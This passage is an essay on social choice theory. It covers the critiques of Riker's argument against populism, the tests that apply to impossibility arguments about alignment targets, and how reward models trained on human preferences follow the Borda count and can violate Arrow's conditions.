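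In his more careful moments, Riker said only that voting results sometimes depend as much on the method as on what people want, and that we usually don't know when. Dowding compares someone who concludes from this alone that voting is meaningless to a man who isn't sure what his wife just said and concludes that he can never be sure what she has said. To support that conclusion, Riker needed manipulation to be common as well as hard to detect, so he relied heavily on historical cases.

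### The election of 1860

Riker's most ambitious case was the election of Abraham Lincoln in 1860. In his account, which Mackie (2009) summarises in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, the Democrats had kept slavery off the national agenda for decades, and their opponents finally broke the Democratic coalition by putting it there. Lincoln, a Republican, won 39.8% of the popular vote. Stephen Douglas, a northern Democrat, won 29.4%, the pro-slavery Democrat John Breckinridge 18.2%, and the compromise candidate John Bell 12.6%.

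Nobody polled these voters about their second and third choices, so Riker estimated them. Tabarrok and Spector (1999), in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, compared his estimates with the average of 13 historians' estimates. The table shows the head-to-head results that each set implies. (Tabarrok and Spector describe some of these contests as closer than this, but the percentages they print give these figures.)

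| Contest | Riker's estimates | Historians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas against Lincoln | Douglas, 54–46 | Douglas, 58–42 |
| Lincoln against Bell | Lincoln, 54–46 | Bell, 52–48 |
| Bell against Douglas | Bell, 52–48 | Douglas, 58–42 |

Riker's estimates produce a cycle, but on the historians' average Douglas beats every other candidate. The main disagreement is about Lincoln's voters. Riker estimated that about three-quarters of them ranked Bell second, while the historians put the share at slightly under half. If just 6% of the voters Riker counted as ranking Lincoln first and Bell second had instead ranked Douglas second, Riker's figures would also show Douglas beating every other candidate, and the cycle would disappear.

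The choice of rule also matters more on Riker's figures, where plurality voting elects Lincoln, the Borda count elects Douglas, and a rule that has everyone vote for two candidates elects Bell. On the historians' figures, Douglas wins under any points system that gives significant weight to second choices. *Antebellum politics concluded* (Mackie 2003) likewise finds that five quite different rules all choose Douglas.

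Lincoln won anyway because the electoral college decided the election, and he took 180 of its 303 votes. He would have had an electoral majority even if all his opponents' popular votes had gone to one candidate. Mackie argues that defenders of democracy don't have to defend this system, whose designers meant it to restrain majorities. That seems right, but it means accepting that the result didn't reflect what most voters wanted. The case for a cycle is much weaker, since it depends on a guess about voters' second choices that most specialists don't share.

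### How far the history refutes Riker

*Democracy Defended* (Mackie 2003) re-examined Riker's other historical cases, including the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery in any land acquired from Mexico. Riker claimed that members of Congress had cyclical preferences over doing nothing, funding the acquisition, and funding it with the ban. According to Mackie, Riker misread a vote in the Congressional record, and correcting the error removes the cycle. Dowding considers this historical work the best part of the book, though he notes that Mackie disregards the flying club example because Mackie finds it distasteful.

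Mackie also argues in *Is Democracy Impossible?* that reasonable rules usually agree, because real people's preferences are at least mildly correlated. Research that Kurrild-Klitgaard surveys partly supports him. In Nicholas Miller's simulations based on English elections from 1992 to 2010, two rules that use full rankings almost always elected the candidate who would beat every other candidate head-to-head, while plurality voting failed to do so about a quarter of the time. Much of the disagreement between rules may come from plurality voting, which ignores everything below first place. But many real elections use it, so Riker's point still applies to them.

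Critics of Mackie accept much of the history but deny that it settles whether the theory is right. Levmore, in *Public Choice Defended*, a review of Mackie's book, compares its findings to discovering that a few obese patients never had the heart attacks a doctor reported. The doctor's examples were bad, but obesity may still cause heart attacks. Levmore also thinks Congress is a poor place to look for cycles, because two parties limit the options and members vote yes or no on one motion at a time.

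Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, argues that Mackie misinterprets laboratory evidence. Mackie took experiments in which committees reached stable decisions to refute the theorems about voting on several dimensions. But the experimenters had deliberately given the participants preferences under which no option beat all others. A committee can settle on one option even though a majority of its members may prefer another. The theorems are about those preferences and don't predict that the committee will keep changing its decision. The rarity of cycles in elections doesn't settle the matter either, because Ingham is concerned with decisions such as how to divide a budget.

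Mackie also accuses Riker of contradicting himself. In *The doctrine of democratic irrationalism* (2003), he says Riker's central argument is that citizens' preferences are unknowable. Yet to show that someone manipulated a vote, Riker had to know what the voters really wanted. A defender could reply that historians can sometimes reconstruct preferences that nobody could verify at the time. This reply removes the contradiction but concedes that preferences are sometimes knowable.

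### Does a popular will have to be a ranking?

Riker assumed that if the people had a will, some rule would correctly turn their preferences into a ranking or a winner. One can accept every theorem and still reject this assumption. Suppose three equal groups rank four options ABCD, BCDA and CADB. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no option beats all the others, but D loses to every other option. Levmore argues that a procedure which narrows thousands of possible options to a few like A, B and C is impressive, even if the final choice among them is arbitrary. On this view, a statement like "the people don't want D" can be true even though the people have no complete ranking.

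Levmore goes too far when he says that no reasonable democratic system would choose an option like D. In the example with 100 voters, A wins under plurality voting even though it loses to both rivals by 60 to 40. The content of an incomplete will is also limited. Ingham considers the demand that a government never adopt a policy if an overwhelming majority thinks an available alternative would be much better. When there are as many options as people, all but one person may prefer some particular alternative to whatever the government picks. The government then cannot meet the demand, though it can always avoid an option that loses to all the others.

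Another reply treats votes as evidence. If a question has a right answer, that answer doesn't depend on the voting rule, and rules differ in how reliably they find it. If three voters each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right about 65% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98%. Dowding points out that Riker first defined the popular will in roughly this way, as the objectively correct common interest, and then switched to preferences without arguing against his first definition. The reply helps populists only where political questions have right answers, and Riker could deny that many do.

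### Does the argument also defeat liberalism?

Riker's liberalism depends on votes too. He thought voting was legitimate and desirable only because it lets people remove officials, as Coleman (2002) explains in *Democracy and social choice*. The political theorist Albert Weale and, in 1986, Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn objected that if votes are too meaningless to show what people want, they are also too meaningless to show whom people want to remove.

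The example with 100 voters shows that whether voters have "rejected" an incumbent depends on the voting rule. If A holds office and B and C are the challengers, sixty voters prefer both challengers to A, but plurality voting keeps A in power. If B holds office instead, majorities prefer B to each challenger, but plurality voting and a runoff both remove B. Riker's argument against populism relied on the winner depending on the rule in the same way. An agenda setter who chooses which challengers run could also influence the result.

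Riker accepted some of this. He described elections as an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". But a random veto gives officials little reason to behave well, since honest officials are as likely to lose their seats as corrupt ones. Mackie therefore describes Riker's liberalism as the random removal of elected officials, and argues that it fails both as a description of democracy and as a justification for it.

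Dowding offers the best defence. Riker called a result "arbitrary" if it doesn't necessarily reflect voters' sincere preferences, and such a result needn't be random. Liberalism requires only that bad officials be more likely to lose than good ones. Suppose an honest official has a 60% chance of re-election, a corrupt one has a 40% chance, and another term is worth $1 million to either. Corruption then costs an official $200,000 on average, so a smaller bribe isn't worth taking. Voters can deter corruption this way even if they sometimes remove good officials and nobody can say what a particular election meant.

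This shows that liberalism can work even when election results are fairly arbitrary. Populism as Riker defined it is more fragile, because it treats particular results as commands, and a command has to be intelligible. But liberalism still needs something to produce the correlation between being a bad official and being removed. If bad officials are the ones voters disapprove of, then election results carry some information about what voters think. If bad officials are the ones who are in fact corrupt or oppressive, then voters must be able to detect this, and the voting rule must turn their judgments into removals often enough. Votes have some meaning in both cases, so a populist can make an equally modest claim, that elections make policies more likely to match what most people want. Mackie thinks any such correlation supports populism. Dowding disagrees, because he sees populism and liberalism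 as two interpretations of the same elections. Even on his view, though, the correlation gives no reason to accept only the liberal interpretation.

A defender of Riker might also say that removing an official is a yes-or-no question, and that with two options, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions and is strategy-proof. But in most elections voters choose between candidates, and someone who dislikes the incumbent may dislike the challenger more. A populist could also put policies to a yes-or-no vote, so the same defense would support government by plebiscite, which Riker opposed.

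Ingham makes a different argument against liberalism, which is that Riker's definition allows regimes that seem undemocratic. Imagine that an incumbent loses only if a challenger gets a majority and a hundred dice then all come up six. Removal is possible, so this system satisfies Riker's definition. We could repair the definition by requiring that any majority be able to guarantee an incumbent's removal. But imagine that only members of a privileged class run for office, and all of them want the same policies, which most of the public opposes. Voters can remove any incumbent, but the replacement will pursue the same policies. To explain what is wrong with this regime, we seem to need to say that policy doesn't respond to what citizens want, which is the kind of claim Riker had ruled out.

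### Which theory would be left?

Ingham concludes that Riker had the implications backwards. If there is no popular will, the most defensible theory is direct democracy, in which citizens make the laws themselves. In an assembly where laws need majority consent, any majority can block any law, whether or not its members' preferences form a cycle. Ingham compares the assembly to a driver, who controls a car even while driving in circles. Citizens who can only elect representatives are like a taxi passenger, who controls the destination only if the driver responds to the passenger's wishes, and so has no control if those wishes are inconsistent.

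The argument is conditional. Ingham doesn't think it is hopeless to define what it means for a government to respond to its citizens, and he admits that control over a car going in circles may not be worth much. He also notes that the philosopher Philip Pettit drew a different conclusion from related paradoxes, in which majority votes on connected questions contradict one another. Pettit thinks these paradoxes are a special problem for direct democracy and support a republican theory, which defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power.

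Others have drawn much less democratic conclusions from Riker's argument. When Mackie asked an acquaintance about the student movement for democracy in China, the acquaintance replied that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be arbitrary, and that China needed paternalistic rule by the Communist Party. Riker himself favoured replacing much of democratic politics with markets. Dowding objects that markets don't reveal what people want from society either. Someone who buys beer instead of champagne may only be short of money, and people bargain as strategically over houses as they vote in elections. The theorems can't support all of these conclusions. Each also depends on a claim about what the favoured system needs in order to work.

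Dowding also faults Mackie for defending populism with the Borda count, which can pick a different winner when someone adds options. In his example, five business professors and four teetotal theologians must choose one drink for a reception. Coffee wins until the organiser adds four more alcoholic drinks, all of which the professors prefer to coffee. Beer then wins, although the theologians can't drink it. Dowding argues that if we think the theologians deserve something to drink, we should give them a right to it, because no count of rankings will reliably measure how much it matters to them. But he is equally critical of some of Riker's conclusions, such as the claim that the US Constitution contains the best liberal institutions.

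Riker's view was close to orthodoxy in American political science in the 1980s, as Mackie recalls, although many social choice theorists never accepted it. Patty and Penn still treat it as controversial in *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (2015). Its empirical claims have held up least well. Even Kurrild-Klitgaard, who is sympathetic to Riker, concluded in 2014 that cycles seem much less common than social choice theorists first thought, and that researchers had moved on to comparing voting rules and studying strategic behaviour. The philosophical dispute is still open. Political scientists have several plausible ways to measure how well policy follows public opinion, but Ingham points out that they have no general definition of responsiveness that also works when, for every available policy, there is another that a majority prefers.

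## What must an argument that only one target is coherent show?

Riker's critics mostly accepted the theorems he cited but objected to the steps he took from them to his conclusion about democracy. An argument that rules out every alignment target but one needs similar steps to get from a theorem to its conclusion. How much the author has to add to the theorem depends on what "impossible" means.

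### Four conclusions

Suppose a committee learns from Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining its members' rankings meets all five conditions. It could conclude that no rule is perfect, assuming only that each condition is worth having. It could still pick the rule whose failures bother it least.

The committee could also conclude that no rule is uniquely best. In the earlier example with 23 voters, three rules chose different winners, and all three might seem defensible. But the theorem doesn't show that no rule is uniquely best, because one imperfect rule may still be clearly better than the others. The committee needs the further premise that nothing else it cares about settles the choice.

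Saying that no rule is acceptable is a much bigger step. It requires that breaking any one of the conditions, even on a single profile, disqualifies a rule. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, shows how easily people could confuse this claim with the claim that no single rule is best. Thomas Kuhn argued that there is "no neutral algorithm" for choosing between scientific theories, because scientists can reasonably disagree about how to weigh criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. He meant that there are too many acceptable algorithms. If a version of Arrow's theorem applied to choosing between theories, and its conditions were minimum standards, there would be none. People might say "there is no algorithm" in either case, but the two claims can't both be true. Only the claim that there are no acceptable algorithms would help an eliminative argument, because if a target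 has several acceptable versions, developers can pick one by tossing a coin.

Finally, the committee could conclude that its goal is incoherent, but even the lack of any acceptable rule wouldn't prove this. Building a bridge lighter than any available material allows is a coherent goal, though engineers can't reach it. A goal is incoherent only if the conflicting conditions are part of what it means, as with finding the largest whole number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Arrow's conditions are not an implicit definition of social choice. So anyone who calls "what the group wants" incoherent has to argue that a group can't want anything unless its wants satisfy Independence and Arrow's other conditions.

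Authors don't always distinguish these conclusions. Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) that alignment is "not well defined", partly because human values don't determine a unique, fixed target, but he grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

### Six tests

The history of social choice theory suggests six questions to ask about any argument of this kind.

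| Test | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Do the conditions fit this problem? | Neutrality looked harmless until Samuelson applied it to dividing chocolates |
| Do the troublesome profiles occur? | Cycles turned out to be rare in large elections |
| How large is the violation when a condition fails? | Majority rule with ties broke pairwise majority far less often than a fixed ranking did |
| Does a slightly weaker condition restore possibility? | Weakening transitivity led to oligarchies, while comparing people's utilities led to workable rules |
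| Is the list of candidates complete? | Arrow's framework left out grades |
| Does the surviving target pass the conditions used against its rivals? | Riker's liberalism relied on the votes he had called meaningless |

Whether the conditions fit depends on what someone uses the theorem for. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, recommends treating Arrow's theorem as a statement about abstract relations, with no mention of voters or preferences. People then apply it by deciding what the symbols stand for. The rule could be a method of counting ballots or a definition of the popular will. An election needs a result whatever the ballots are, but a definition of the popular will might allow that the people sometimes have no will, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it in the same way.

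The frequency of cycles also matters more in some applications than in others. A town choosing a voting rule can tolerate a rare cycle. But Ingham considers the principle that an election result is legitimate only if the people think it no worse than any other available result. He imagines a fair election with honest candidates and well-informed voters, in which majority preferences form a cycle. If the people prefer whatever a majority prefers, no result would be legitimate, even though nobody has done anything wrong. Supporters of the principle can't reply that this never happens, because they intend the principle to cover imaginary cases too. Likewise, an alignment target can be a procedure for developers to run or a definition of what it means to be aligned, and rare failures count less against a procedure than against a definition.

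In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) measured how badly voting rules fail by scoring them from 0 to 1, rather than pass or fail, on 1,070 Scottish council elections. For Independence, they removed each candidate in turn, recounted the votes, and counted how many pairs of remaining candidates swapped order. In a five-candidate race in Renfrewshire in 2022, the Borda count produced two of 30 possible swaps, for a score of 0.93. The single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, produced eight, for a score of 0.73. It also ranked one pair of candidates in an order that fewer than a third of voters supported, while the Borda count agreed with every majority. Across all the elections, the Borda count most often scored highest. But Sana and colleagues avoid calling these fairness scores, because stability and agreement with majorities can conflict with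 giving minorities their share of seats.

Violations aren't always rare, though. Arrow's theorem guarantees only one bad profile. If n voters rank three options at random, the chance of hitting that profile is 6⁻ⁿ, which for 100 voters is less than one in 10⁷⁷. But Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, proved that if a rule satisfies Independence, the chance of a cycle stays above a fixed level however many voters there are, unless the rule is close to one of the few that never produce a cycle, such as a dictatorship. According to *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020), an earlier calculation by Guilbaud had covered only pairwise majority voting. Mossel's result assumes random rankings, which produce many more cycles than real voters do.

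It's hard to know whether a list of candidates is complete. In Okasha's example of ranking scientific theories, someone who considered only algorithms that combine rankings would overlook the Bayesian method, a standard method of scientific reasoning. Bayesians multiply a theory's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. This meets Arrow's other conditions, restated for numbers, because the numbers carry more information than rankings.

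A target that survives the argument may also look better than its rivals only because its hard choices are less visible. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views only moves the need for moral commitments elsewhere, often to where it is hard to see.

### What a repair costs

People who defend a target against an impossibility theorem can make the opposite mistake of saying "just drop a condition" and stopping there. Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, review several repairs to voting rules that don't work. If a group gives up weak Pareto and requires only that any option be able to rank above any other, but keeps unrestricted domain, social ordering and Independence, somebody must be either a dictator or an "inverse dictator", whose strict preferences the group always reverses. Restricting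 the domain doesn't help much in practice either, since no constitution can throw out an election whenever the ballots fail some mathematical test.

Weakening only Independence or only transitivity still leads to impossibility results, some of which give individuals a veto. But Holliday and Kelley prove that weakening both can avoid such results. They compare two profiles in which voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B and voter 2 prefers B to A.

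| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycle | ABC | BAC | ABC |
| Cycle | ABC | BCA | CAB |

Without the cycle, it seems reasonable to put A above B. With the cycle, the three options are in symmetrical positions, so a rule that treats all voters and options alike can't put A above B without making the group's preference cyclic too. Independence requires the same ranking of A and B in both profiles. Holliday and Kelley's replacement lets the lead that A needs over B depend on the rest of the profile, so a lead of one vote can be enough in one case and not in the other. A variant of ranked pairs satisfies this condition, but the group then sometimes has no preference between two options even though a majority does.

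It is also not enough to show that one of the conditions doesn't fit. The philosopher Michael Morreau argued that Arrow's theorem poses no threat to the choice between scientific theories, because no evidence could change which of two theories is simpler, so many profiles can never arise. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, agreed that this makes the unrestricted domain condition too strong. But Arrow's other conditions also conflict on many smaller domains, and Morreau hadn't shown that the domain of theory choice wasn't one of them.

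Okasha reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark. If there are only two criteria, say simplicity and accuracy, and neither allows ties, some rule meets the other conditions. But among any three theories, a single criterion alone decides at least one pair. For example, if A is simpler than B and B is simpler than C, a rule could always rank A first and let accuracy decide between B and C. Neither criterion is a dictator, but B could never rank above A, however accurate B was.

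### Testing a theorem about advice

The same tests apply to impossibility theorems that aren't about voting. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI can help people with good intentions without also helping people with bad ones. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoffs but can't always work out their best strategies. An AI can, and it gives public advice without knowing who will use it.

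For a small example, suppose the defender guards one of two gates and the attacker chooses one to attack. These are the defender's payoffs.

| | Attack north | Attack south |
|---|---|---|
| Guard north | 4 | 1 |
| Guard south | 2 | 3 |

The defender should pick a gate at random, guarding north a quarter of the time. This guarantees her an average of 2.5 wherever the attack comes. The attacker should choose each gate half the time, which stops her from averaging more than 2.5. This game is easy to solve by hand, but in a game with thousands of options it is hard to find out which ones to use. In almost all games, an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can work out which options to use, and can then find his own best strategy by solving a set of linear equations.

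Mattsson and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about these games. If the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, as well as problems like linear equations, an AI's advice can't meet all three of these conditions:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
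- No situational awareness: the same advice, and everything needed to interpret it, is available to both players.

Any two of the conditions are compatible if the attacker needs help to find his best strategy. The AI can advise the defender privately, publish its advice, or give none.

The harmlessness condition is weak, which makes the theorem stronger. But it concerns what the attacker can work out, not the damage he does. A defender who follows the advice still averages at least 2.5 if the attacker has read it too, and loses only the chance that he would have made a mistake. The advice is more dangerous if the attacker reads it and she doesn't.

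The theorem also matters only if there are games the attacker can't solve alone. Computers can solve zero-sum games like these in polynomial time, so the existence of such games depends on an unproved conjecture that an attacker with the assumed abilities can't solve some of these problems. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a harder game, in which the defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets. The attacker should hit one target two-thirds of the time if an exactly equal division exists, and each target half the time if it doesn't. Determining whether one exists is NP-hard, as is working out how to manipulate the single transferable vote. But the defender's best strategy uses an equal division whenever there is one, so the attacker can learn whether one exists from the published strategy.

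The theorem does not establish how large the tradeoff is. An AI would violate maximal helpfulness whether it withheld advice in one game or in every game. Mattsson and colleagues say it is unclear in this model whether giving up a little helpfulness could make an AI completely harmless.

A second model, in which the players lack information instead of computing power, allows more progress. One game has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation lets the defender win in two of them and the attacker win in the other two. Each player wins half the time whether the AI reveals everything or nothing. But if the AI reveals the situation only when it favours the defender, she wins three-quarters of the time.

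But selective disclosure doesn't always work. If both players are searching for the same treasure, public advice helps them equally. Disclosure can even backfire when the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an AI on her side can prove which. If she is strong, the AI has an incentive to reveal it to deter an attack, so the attacker will take silence as a sign of weakness. In Mattsson and colleagues' example, this lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5.

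Developers could also give the AI situational awareness, for instance by vetting users. But an attacker will pose as a defender if the advice is worth more to him than the effort. The AI could instead give less precise advice, though developers face commercial pressure to satisfy users' requests.

The theorem shows that no public adviser is perfect under these assumptions. It doesn't make "helpful and harmless" an incoherent goal, since an AI that knows whom it is advising can be both. It also doesn't support replacing that goal with doing what each user asks. An AI that gave every user the best available strategy would be maximally helpful but would fail the harmlessness condition in every game.

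## Which of Arrow's conditions does training on human feedback give up?

A reward model gives every response a number, so it produces a ranking, whatever the annotators prefer. If annotators always choose the response they like better, their choices depend only on their rankings. By Arrow's theorem, training must then violate weak Pareto, Independence or non-dictatorship. In the simplest setting it violates Independence, because it ranks responses the way the Borda count does.

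### Why rewards follow the Borda count

Take one prompt and a fixed list of responses. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Suppose developers have unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and the reward model can give each response y any score r(y). The Bradley–Terry model predicts that an annotator will choose y over z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Training looks for the scores that minimise this loss, summed over all ordered pairs of different responses:

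L(r) = −Σ P(y, z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z))

The loss is large when annotators often make choices that the model considers unlikely.

At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For each rival z, two terms contain r(y), one for the annotators who chose y and one for those who chose z. Together their slope is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). Adding these up over all of y's rivals and setting the total to zero gives

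Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda score, because a ranking gives y one point for each response below it. The model therefore predicts each response's average win rate correctly, even if its predictions for particular pairs are wrong.

One response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward. To show this, we add ½ to both sides. Since σ(0) = ½, the right side now includes a comparison of y with itself, so it equals f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over every response z on the list. The claim follows because f is the same for all responses and always increases with t.

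Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it to rate players in tournaments. The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. This assumption fails if everyone prefers one response to all the others, because the loss then keeps falling as that response's score rises. Adding a small penalty on large scores restores the minimum without changing the order.

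In an earlier example, three voters ranked the options ABC and two ranked them BCA, and B won under the Borda count. Suppose annotators rank three responses in the same proportions, 60% ABC and 40% BCA.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

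B gets the highest reward, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that only 42% would choose A over B. Without C, A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's.

Like the Borda count, training also violates Independence when the list of responses is fixed. If the 40% moved C to last place, A would overtake B.

The other conditions hold in this setting. If everyone prefers y to z, then y gets at least as many votes as z against any third response and every vote against z, so its Borda score is higher. No annotator is a dictator, because their votes all count equally.

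B may not be a bad choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses. Its critics complain that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### From scores to behaviour

Training the language model can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to the original probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly developers push the model towards high rewards. If the original model gave A, B and C equally often, then with β = 1 the trained model gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With β = 10, it gives B 95% of the time.

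Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. In the example, this puts A first. But the Copeland rule also violates Independence. On Condorcet's profile (ABC, BCA, CAB), each response beats one other, so all three tie. If voter 3 moves C to last place, A beats both B and C and ranks first, although no voter has changed their ranking of A against B.

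Either way, the ranking can fail to reflect how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the Borda count tends to give too little weight to very high or very low utilities. In the paper's example, preference learning underweights a minority of low-income students who care a lot about hearing about Pell Grants, a form of US student aid.

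More data won't necessarily solve this if each annotator makes only one comparison, because such data can't distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators who strongly disagree with each other. But Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the mix of preferences, under some assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

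### Near-duplicates

Violating Independence is a practical problem for chatbots because developers compare model-generated responses, many of which may be paraphrases of each other. Suppose 70% of annotators rank three responses ABC and 30% rank them BCA. A wins 70% of its comparisons on average and B wins 65%. Now add a paraphrase of C that annotators like exactly as much as C. A's average stays at 70%, but B's rises to 77% because everyone prefers B to both versions of C, so B now gets the highest reward.

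Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. C and its paraphrase then share roughly the weight that C had alone, and A keeps its lead. If preferences change smoothly between similar responses, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the rewards of the other responses. But developers have to decide how to measure similarity, and a different measure can produce different rewards.

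### When unanimity fails too

So far every response has had its own score, but a real reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared. It therefore calculates scores from features of the response, and this restriction can make it violate weak Pareto as well.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response is represented by a list of numbers, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. They prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of other convex losses, can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

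*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure using an example with one annotator and a limit on the size of the weights. The table shows a version of this example in which the annotator's weights are 0.5 and 1, and the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1. The best fit has weights of about 1.00 and 0.05.

| Response | Features | Annotator's score | Fitted reward |
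|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotator prefers B to C, but the fitted model ranks C above B. A differs from the others mainly in the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight there lets the model predict A's two wins confidently. That reduces the loss by more than ranking B and C correctly would.

This can happen in Bradley–Terry training even without an explicit limit. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large gap between the two scores raises the training loss because some annotators choose the lower-scoring response. Disagreement on some pairs can therefore keep the weights small and lead the model to rank another pair in the opposite order from the one every annotator prefers.

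Ge and colleagues also show that even when some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair, Bradley–Terry training can produce one that doesn't. (Their proof has a mistake, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, say it can be corrected.) Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair also sometimes violates unanimity, by reversing a preference everyone shares.

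Ge and colleagues do find a linear rule that satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the best Copeland score. This requires at least one linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues guarantee one by assuming that each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that developers can't check this without collecting complete rankings.

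More flexible reward models don't necessarily preserve unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitable limits on its parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks, including transformers, that work from fixed features. Developers often train the features along with the rest of the reward model, and these theorems don't cover that case.

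Changing the data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that linear training respects unanimity, even for pairs nobody has compared, if the differences between compared responses have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions. The training can still overrule majorities, but they question whether following every majority is desirable. If annotators fell into two groups with different weights, a model that followed every majority would have to switch completely from one group's weights to the other's as soon as the second group passed 50%.

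Unanimity is rare in large groups of annotators, so these failures may matter more in constitutional AI. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each written principle as a voter. With only a few principles, one response can easily be better than another on all of them, but a reward model could still prefer the worse one.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured such failures on data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. They fitted linear rewards to samples of 500 questions, using a fixed set of 768 features. Bradley–Terry training reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their method, which penalises reversals directly, reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. A linear reward could therefore avoid most of the reversals. But these figures come from the rankings the rewards were fitted to, so they don't show which method would do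 better on new responses.

### Do annotators produce cycles?

The problems so far arise even without cycles. In the 60–40 example, scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C would agree with every majority, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't produce such scores. When majority preferences form a cycle, as in Condorcet's profile, no scores can agree with every majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, leaving ties aside, this is the only case in which no such scores exist.

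The paper proves that, with at least three annotators, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, both for random rankings and in the Luce model, where each response has a weight. In that model, an annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. All annotators choose independently using the same weights, which stay within fixed limits however many responses there are.

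Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but adding annotators can make cycles less likely. In the Luce model, each annotator has a two-thirds chance of preferring a response with weight 2 to one with weight 1, so a majority of a large enough group will almost certainly share that preference. If the weights all differ and the list of responses is fixed, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as annotators are added. The Luce probabilities also fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with each reward equal to the logarithm of the response's weight. The near-certain cycles therefore come from small panels ranking many responses, and needn't reflect any lasting disagreement in the population.

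Nobody seems to have published a count of majority cycles in real feedback on chatbots. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a way of building reward models that corrects or down-weights annotations when they create cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. The project's developers evidently expect cycles, but some could come from mistakes by individual annotators.

Dong and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They divide a reward model's error into two parts: information lost because the features don't distinguish some responses, and the mismatch between people's choices and any single set of scores. In tests on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, richer features reduced the information loss but increased the mismatch, and the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features. A model with coarse features can avoid a cycle by treating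 two of the responses in it as identical. But the mismatch is also positive in the 60–40 example, which has no cycles, so it doesn't measure them.

Developers also see feedback from only some people on some questions. In 2024, Tianyi Qiu proposed representative social choice, a framework in which a finite sample stands in for the population, and proved impossibility theorems similar to Arrow's. More data can reduce sampling error, but it can't reconcile conditions that conflict even when everyone's preferences are known.

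### Choosing by lottery

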